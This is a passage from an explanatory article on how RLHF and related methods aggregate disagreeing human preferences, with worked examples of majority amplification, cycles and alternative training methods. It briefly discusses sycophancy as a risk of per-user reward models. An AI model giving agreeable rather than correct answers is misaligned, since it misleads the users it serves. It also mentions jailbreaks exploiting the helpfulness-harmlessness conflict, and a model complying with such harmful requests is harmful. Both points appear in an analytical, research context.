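Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state this as a theorem for two responses, covering both RLHF and DPO. The best policy's probability for a response is proportional to the reference model's probability times $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer that response. They report that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which means raising people's preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. The table shows how often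 the best policy would produce A, again starting from an even split:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The model's responses match the split among the raters only when $\beta$ is 1. At 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the model gives the response the majority prefers nearly nine times out of ten, even if that majority is only 51%.

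Training pushes real policies in this direction, but they should be less extreme than those in the table because developers usually stop training before the policy reaches its theoretical best.

With more than two responses, the policy amplifies the Borda ranking. In the earlier example, B leads A by 0.31. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy produces B more than 95% of the time, even though 60% of the raters prefer A.

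Slocum and colleagues attribute this effect to the KL penalty, even though a policy without any penalty would produce the top-scoring response every time. They argue that a single coefficient, $\beta$, controls both how closely the policy follows the reference model and how varied its responses are. A developer who lowers $\beta$ so that the policy can learn new behaviour also makes its output more uniform.

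### Lost variety

The same mathematics applies to choices that hardly anyone cares about, such as which of two synonyms to use. If raters very slightly prefer one, the best policy can use it most of the time. Halpern and colleagues use the term preference collapse for this narrowing of a policy's output around a few high-scoring responses.

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on HH-RLHF and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. In both stories they print, a Dr. Amelia looks after her ailing father. When they generated 100 stories, the model kept repeating the same name, gender and family relationship. Sampling at a higher temperature brought more variety but also strings of nonsense. Slocum and colleagues also cite Kobak and colleagues (2024), who found that words typical of ChatGPT became far more common in academic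 papers after its release.

This evidence fits the theory, but doesn't establish that amplifying majority preferences is the main cause. The Mistral model had already been trained to follow instructions, which could have narrowed its writing, and overoptimisation can also make outputs repetitive.

Less variety can also reduce a model's ability to solve problems. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. A model that has learned to try constructions almost every time will probably fail on a problem that needs coordinates, even with many attempts.

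On the other hand, amplification is useful when the minority is simply mistaken. If raters recognise the correct answer only 60% of the time, a policy that gives it 98% of the time is much more reliable than they are. Slocum and colleagues accept this, noting that raters disagree on 37% of HH-RLHF comparisons and that much of this disagreement is thought to be noise. They suggest that noise is one reason their own models got worse when they reduced the amplification too far. But training amplifies a 60/40 split in the same way whether the 40% are wrong or just want something else.

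### Cycles, broken unanimity and worst cases

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, also has results on the limits of any single score, the oldest of which concerns majority cycles. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

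To fit these majorities, the reward model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, each by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. These gaps add up to 2.08, but the gaps between scores around a loop always add up to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three the same score. The reference model then in effect determines which one the policy favours, because the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the three.

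Dong and colleagues cite a theorem that, when preferences are general, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of raters grows. They also argue that representing the responses in more detail can make the problem worse. A reward model that represents A and C identically doesn't have to fit all three majorities, while one that distinguishes all three responses does. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, a more detailed reward model could always assign the same scores as a coarser one, and so do at least as well. The advantage of less detail must therefore come from limited data or from restrictions on how the models were fitted.

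A reward model can even rank two responses in the opposite order from every rater. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) showing that this can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and is trained with any of a broad class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

A made-up case with a single feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is a number $\theta$ times the length of the answer in paragraphs. Everyone prefers two paragraphs to one, and one to ten. Both comparisons with the ten-paragraph answer push $\theta$ down, and they have much more effect than the comparison between one paragraph and two because the difference in length is greater. The best fit is $\theta \approx -0.39$, which scores one paragraph above two even though everyone prefers two.

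This can't happen under the conditions of the Borda theorem, where every response can have its own score. The linear case is a simplification, but Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the result to richer kinds of reward. The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common.

Gölz and colleagues (2025), whose results Halpern and colleagues also report, study how much average value a policy can lose by learning only from comparisons. They measure the loss by distortion, the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 5 means that the trained policy achieves a fifth of the highest possible average value.

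They assume that each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and picks A over B with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(r_A-r_B)\big)$, where $\eta$ measures how decisively people choose. At an $\eta$ of 5, someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time. For large $\eta$ and at least three responses, the worst-case distortion of RLHF without a KL penalty is at least about $\eta$ and grows no faster than $\eta^2$. The worst case gets worse as people become more decisive because their hesitation was the only sign of how much they cared.

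RLHF is only partly responsible for this, because if each rater contributes one comparison, no method of turning the comparisons into a policy can guarantee a distortion below about $\eta/2$. These results are for the worst-case population, so they don't predict how much value a typical chatbot loses.

### When there has to be one answer

Ouyang and colleagues write that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) starts with systems whose decisions affect several people at the same time, such as one that allocates donated kidneys. Two people who disagree about who should get a kidney can't each have their own version of the decision, so a single model has to settle the matter. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that such a choice has to be made, but object that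 RLHF makes it without anyone examining it.

A chatbot's default answer has something in common with the kidney, since the model has to reply to a new user without knowing which group they belong to. Suppose 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B. A model that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time looks fairer, but it satisfies only

$$0.6\times 0.6+0.4\times 0.4=52\%$$

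because it often gives people the answer that the other group wanted. By this measure, the amplified policy is nearly as good as it can be without knowing more about the user.

However, the same people lose out each time. Members of the minority get the answer they prefer in 40% of their conversations under the mixed policy but in 2% under the amplified policy, and this holds for every question on which they are outnumbered. The calculation also treats every user as equally affected, which was not true of the students who needed the Pell Grant. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of labellers from that group should perhaps count for more. Developers could do this only if they recorded who gave each label.

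## Ways of learning from people who disagree

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to pooling everyone's labels into a single score. These change the reward model, the loss, the KL penalty, the goal of training or the way developers collect labels. Some work with ordinary comparisons, while others require a record of which rater gave each label. Outsiders can't tell whether any leading chatbot uses them, because developers don't publish their full training details.

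### Predicting a range of scores

An ordinary reward model can give a response a score of 0 because everyone is indifferent to it, or because half the raters love it and half hate it. In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the model to predict a range of plausible scores instead. A wide range suggests that the choice depends on something missing from the data, such as who the rater was. The method trains on ordinary comparisons and doesn't need raters' identities.

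They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model detected this mixture without being given any information about it, and its predictions were uncertain where the two goals conflicted. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to comply with a harmful request, exploit this conflict.

Suppose a dangerous answer would score 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while a refusal would score −1 and 1. The averages are 0.5 and 0, so the dangerous answer ranks higher. If the developer subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the scores become −3 and −1, and the refusal ranks higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues report that this kind of risk-averse scoring dramatically reduced how often the reward model preferred jailbroken responses. This result concerns the reward model, and a chatbot trained with it could still behave differently.

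The method resembles the pessimistic ensembles used against overoptimisation, but those respond to disagreement between models, which more data can reduce, whereas disagreement between people remains however much data there is. A wide range can also come from hesitation over a difficult choice, so it doesn't prove that people disagree. Penalising wide ranges can count against an answer that a few people badly need and most find useless, such as information about the Pell Grant.

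### Counting wins instead of margins

Aouad and colleagues keep the single score but change the loss, aiming to recover what people value on average. Their sign estimator considers only whether the reward model puts the chosen response ahead, and ignores the size of the lead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sign}}(r)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sign}\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

This works if people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B on average, but half the population values A at 3 more than B and the other half at 1 less. The two halves pick A 95% and 27% of the time, so A wins 61% of comparisons. If the average gap were zero, a symmetric spread would produce a tie. The majority therefore always favours the response with the higher average value. The assumption excludes the earlier case of 70% mild supporters and 30% strong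 opponents, where the sign estimator would also pick the wrong option.

To test the method, the researchers simulated 200 people. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions, and asked how likely that person would be to prefer each response in a pair, using 43,834 pairs in total. This gave them a known average preference, which they represented as a direction in the space of the responses' features. The direction learned by standard reward training was 63° away from the true one, while the sign estimator's was 41° away. The sign estimator's reward ranked under 8% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with about 13% for standard training.

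The simulated preferences didn't meet the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some asymmetry. But a single language model simulated all 200 people, and the experiment tested only the rewards, not policies trained on them.

Developers can use the new loss in an existing pipeline without collecting different data. Training is somewhat harder because the sign function is flat almost everywhere, so the researchers used a smooth approximation and gradually sharpened it. Their error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels. The method recovers only the order of the responses, not the scale of their scores, so a developer would have to choose $\beta$ again.

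### Separating variety from the reference model

Even with a perfect reward model, the policy can turn a 60/40 split into near-unanimity. Slocum and colleagues address this amplification by splitting the KL penalty into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ measures how improbable the policy's responses are under the reference model, and the entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how varied they are. RLHF and DPO give both parts the same weight, $\beta$. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, $\alpha$, and maximises

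$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\alpha\,H(\pi)$$

With two responses, the best policy gives each one a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer it. The table shows what happens when 60% prefer A and $\beta = 0.1$. The middle column assumes the reference model produces A and B equally often.

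| α | How often the policy gives A | What reference odds of 1,000 to 1 become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (RLHF and DPO) | 98% | 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 32 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 60% | 2 to 1 |

With $\alpha$ at 1, the policy reproduces the split among raters. But raising $\alpha$ also weakens the influence of the reference model, which makes fluent text far more probable than nonsense. This weaker influence, along with noisy labels, may help explain why quality fell at high values of $\alpha$ in the experiments. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1.

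Soft Preference Learning can train on the same comparisons as DPO, using a similar loss and no extra networks. Developers can already get variety with less computation by sampling each token at a higher temperature. Slocum and colleagues compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at a higher temperature on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using three measures of quality and three of variety. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off in all nine combinations of these measures. When DPO used more careful sampling rules, Soft Preference Learning did better in six of the nine.

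They also trained a model to solve mathematics problems. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and more varied policies were worse when they had only one attempt. With 128 attempts at hard grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO at a higher temperature. The researchers drew only 200 problems from each dataset, so the 4% difference may be due to chance. On multiple-choice tests, Soft Preference Learning also made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, without lowering accuracy.

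With more variety, a member of the minority will get their preferred answer more often, but only by chance, because variety alone doesn't match answers to the people who prefer them.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model for each group of raters, then train one policy for whichever group it serves worst. Nobody has to define the groups in advance. The algorithm assigns raters to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each reward model to its raters and repeats. The policy then maximises the lowest group's average reward, with the usual KL penalty:

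$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward model. Suppose 80% of people value response A at 1 and C at 0.7, while the other 20% value A at 0 and C at 0.7. The average favours A, by 0.8 to 0.7. MaxMin-RLHF favours C, because A leaves the minority with nothing.

Chakraborty and colleagues used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. In their data, the majority wanted a positive tone and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted concise text and didn't care about tone. A policy trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive reviews but ignored conciseness, although the two preferences don't conflict. The researchers report that MaxMin-RLHF did better than existing methods in experiments with GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2.

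The MaxMin-RLHF paper proves an "impossibility result" for training with a single reward. The smaller a group is and the more unusual its preferences are, the further the trained policy falls short of what would be best for that group. But the benchmark is a policy made for that group alone. When groups conflict, no shared policy can match that benchmark for all of them, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces.

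Deciding which group is worst off is harder. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would fit its choices equally well, but that group might then never count as worst off. The method therefore needs a way to put the groups' scores on a common scale. It can also give a lot of influence to a small group of careless or hostile raters.

MaxMin-RLHF needs data that link several comparisons to each rater, and training takes more compute. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less compute-intensive way to combine preferences, lists unstable training, the need for several reward models and compute-heavy reinforcement learning among the drawbacks. Finding the groups is also difficult. When Aouad and colleagues tried the grouping algorithm on simulated people, it estimated the average preference better than standard training with two groups,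 but performance got worse with three or five. The sign estimator did better than any of these, although MaxMin-RLHF isn't designed to estimate an average.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a compromise that maximises average welfare while keeping every person's welfare above a chosen floor. They tested it on the choices that 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset made between language-model responses. Both pooled RLHF and maximising average welfare without a floor left some people worse off than if a model had chosen between the responses at random. The floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

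### A policy that no other policy beats

All of these methods reduce preferences to scores, whether for one group or several. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Since it doesn't score responses individually, it can represent a majority cycle.

Suppose 40% of raters rank three responses B, C, A, another 30% rank them A, B, C, and the remaining 30% rank them C, A, B. The table shows how often the response in each row wins:

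| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| B | 40% | | 70% | 55% |
| C | 70% | 30% | | 50% |

Response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A standard reward model would score B highest because it has the best average win rate. But a policy that always gave B would lose 60% of the time to one that always gave A. A policy that always gave A would likewise usually lose to one that always gave C, and a policy that always gave C would usually lose to one that always gave B.

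A mixture can avoid this. If the policy gives A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% of the time, its win rate against a policy that always gives A is

$$0.4\times 50\%+0.4\times 40\%+0.2\times 70\%=50\%$$

where identical responses count as a tie. The result is also 50% against B and against C, so no policy can beat this mixture more than half the time. Game theory calls this a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy.

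Voting theorists already knew this solution as a maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras described in 1965. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for using it to train language models. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the result, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy can.

However, mixing helps only when preferences form a cycle. Nash learning changes which response wins, but it doesn't help an outvoted minority. If 51% of raters prefer A to B and there are no other responses, the equilibrium is to give A every time. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning therefore amplifies a narrow majority even more than ordinary RLHF does with the penalty.

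Its strongest theoretical result concerns average value. According to Halpern and colleagues, Gölz and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries achieve the lowest possible worst-case distortion, the limit of about $\eta/2$ mentioned earlier. The guarantee also holds with a KL penalty, if the policy is compared with others that stay equally close to the reference model.

A computer can calculate the equilibrium exactly when there are only a handful of responses. A language model has far too many possible responses for this, so training approaches the equilibrium by having the policy compete with versions of itself. A naive form of this training can cycle. In the example, the best reply to a policy that always gives A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A again.

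*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) addresses this by training the policy against a mixture of its current and initial versions. The paper proves that this approach reaches the equilibrium when the policy is a simple table of probabilities, and tests related algorithms on summarisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the theory assumes the preference model is known. In practice, developers have to learn it from imperfect labels. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a simple form of self-play that is equivalent to running IPO on fresh responses. It identifies a possible source of instability, adds a step to stabilise training, and applies the resulting algorithm to language models.

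Nash learning can use ordinary comparisons, without a record of which rater made each one. The main extra work is generating responses from both the policy and its opponent throughout training.

### A reward for each user

If people want different answers, a chatbot can also try to give each of them their own. Few users will provide enough comparisons to train a separate reward model. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that instead learn a few shared components and estimate how much each matters to a given user:

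$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k}w_{u,k}\,r_k(x,y)$$

One component might reflect how detailed a response is, and another how reassuring it is. A few choices can then be enough to estimate a new user's weights $w_{u,k}$, and a small add-on to the language model can adapt its responses. The developer needs to store each user's preferences, and new users get a default until they have made some choices.

The main objection to adapting a model to a person's views is that it may reinforce them and narrow what the person reads. Sycophancy is a concrete example, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and a reward model fitted to one user would learn that user's preference for agreement.

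Supporters reply that personalisation can have limits. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper that introduced Community Alignment, treats the ability to represent diverse preferences as an intermediate step and does not recommend that models follow every preference. A developer could, for instance, let users choose the tone and length of an answer but not its facts. This reply is reasonable, but somebody still has to set the limits for everyone, so personalisation only reduces how much must be decided collectively.

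Halpern and colleagues describe one option between a single policy for everyone and a separate policy for each user. Their method fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the split among raters, without first sorting people into groups. A chatbot could use these models to show several answers side by side, or to write a statement that people with different views could accept.

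### Collecting labels that reveal disagreement

None of these methods can recover a preference that raters had no chance to express. If a model writes two stories about a Dr. Amelia caring for her father, someone who wants a different kind of story can't say so by choosing between them. More raters from more countries would not help if they all saw the same pair.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* illustrates with experiments that existing ways of collecting comparisons can't teach a model certain preferences. It presents the Community Alignment dataset, an attempt to collect more useful data, as a resource for methods that represent a wider range of people. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people in Community Alignment often wanted opposite things from a response, whereas people in data on kidney allocation and food donations mostly agreed on what mattered and differed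 in how strongly they felt.

Asking each rater more than one question also helps to tell indifferent raters from strongly divided ones, whose single labels can look identical. If each rater gives two labels, indifferent raters will contradict themselves about half the time, while committed ones will almost always repeat their choice. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. A developer could then optimise for the average, the worst-off group or something in between. How long a person takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

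### Raters who exaggerate

Besides misreporting which response they prefer, raters can exaggerate how much they care. Suppose three people want answers of 2, 4 and 9 paragraphs, and the developer aims for the average of 5. The person who wants 9 can raise the average to 9 by claiming to want 21. When raters compare responses instead of stating a number, they can exaggerate by always picking the same side, even when they are nearly indifferent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such consistent choices imply a large gap in value.

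Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one strategic rater among $k$ can be enough to produce a substantially misaligned policy. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, and they prove that any fully strategyproof method must perform $k$ times worse than the best policy, presumably in the worst case.

Their own method is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes a cautious version of the median. In the example, the median is 4 paragraphs, and the third person can't change it by asking for 21 instead of 9. With more raters and labels, the method approaches the best policy if the data cover the relevant responses well enough.

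Wojtowicz and colleagues proposed other strategyproof rules in 2026. One holds a separate vote on each question, in which extra support for an option can never count against it. Voters only choose a side, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. Another, known as random dictatorship, picks a person at random for each question and follows their choice. Lying can't help, because a person's answer matters only when it decides the outcome. A single model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

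Random dictatorship can do very badly when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. This situation did not arise in the four datasets examined, which included trolley problems, and the loss of welfare was limited. The guarantees assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof as raters' choices become fully consistent. Their setting differs from that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who reach a seemingly contradictory result by studying noisy labels in limited numbers. Raters who already choose with complete consistency can't exaggerate by becoming more consistent. The proof also covers a model that picks between two options with the probabilities learned from the labels, without the further optimisation that turns a narrow lead into a near-certainty.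 That optimisation gives raters more reason to try to change which option is ahead.
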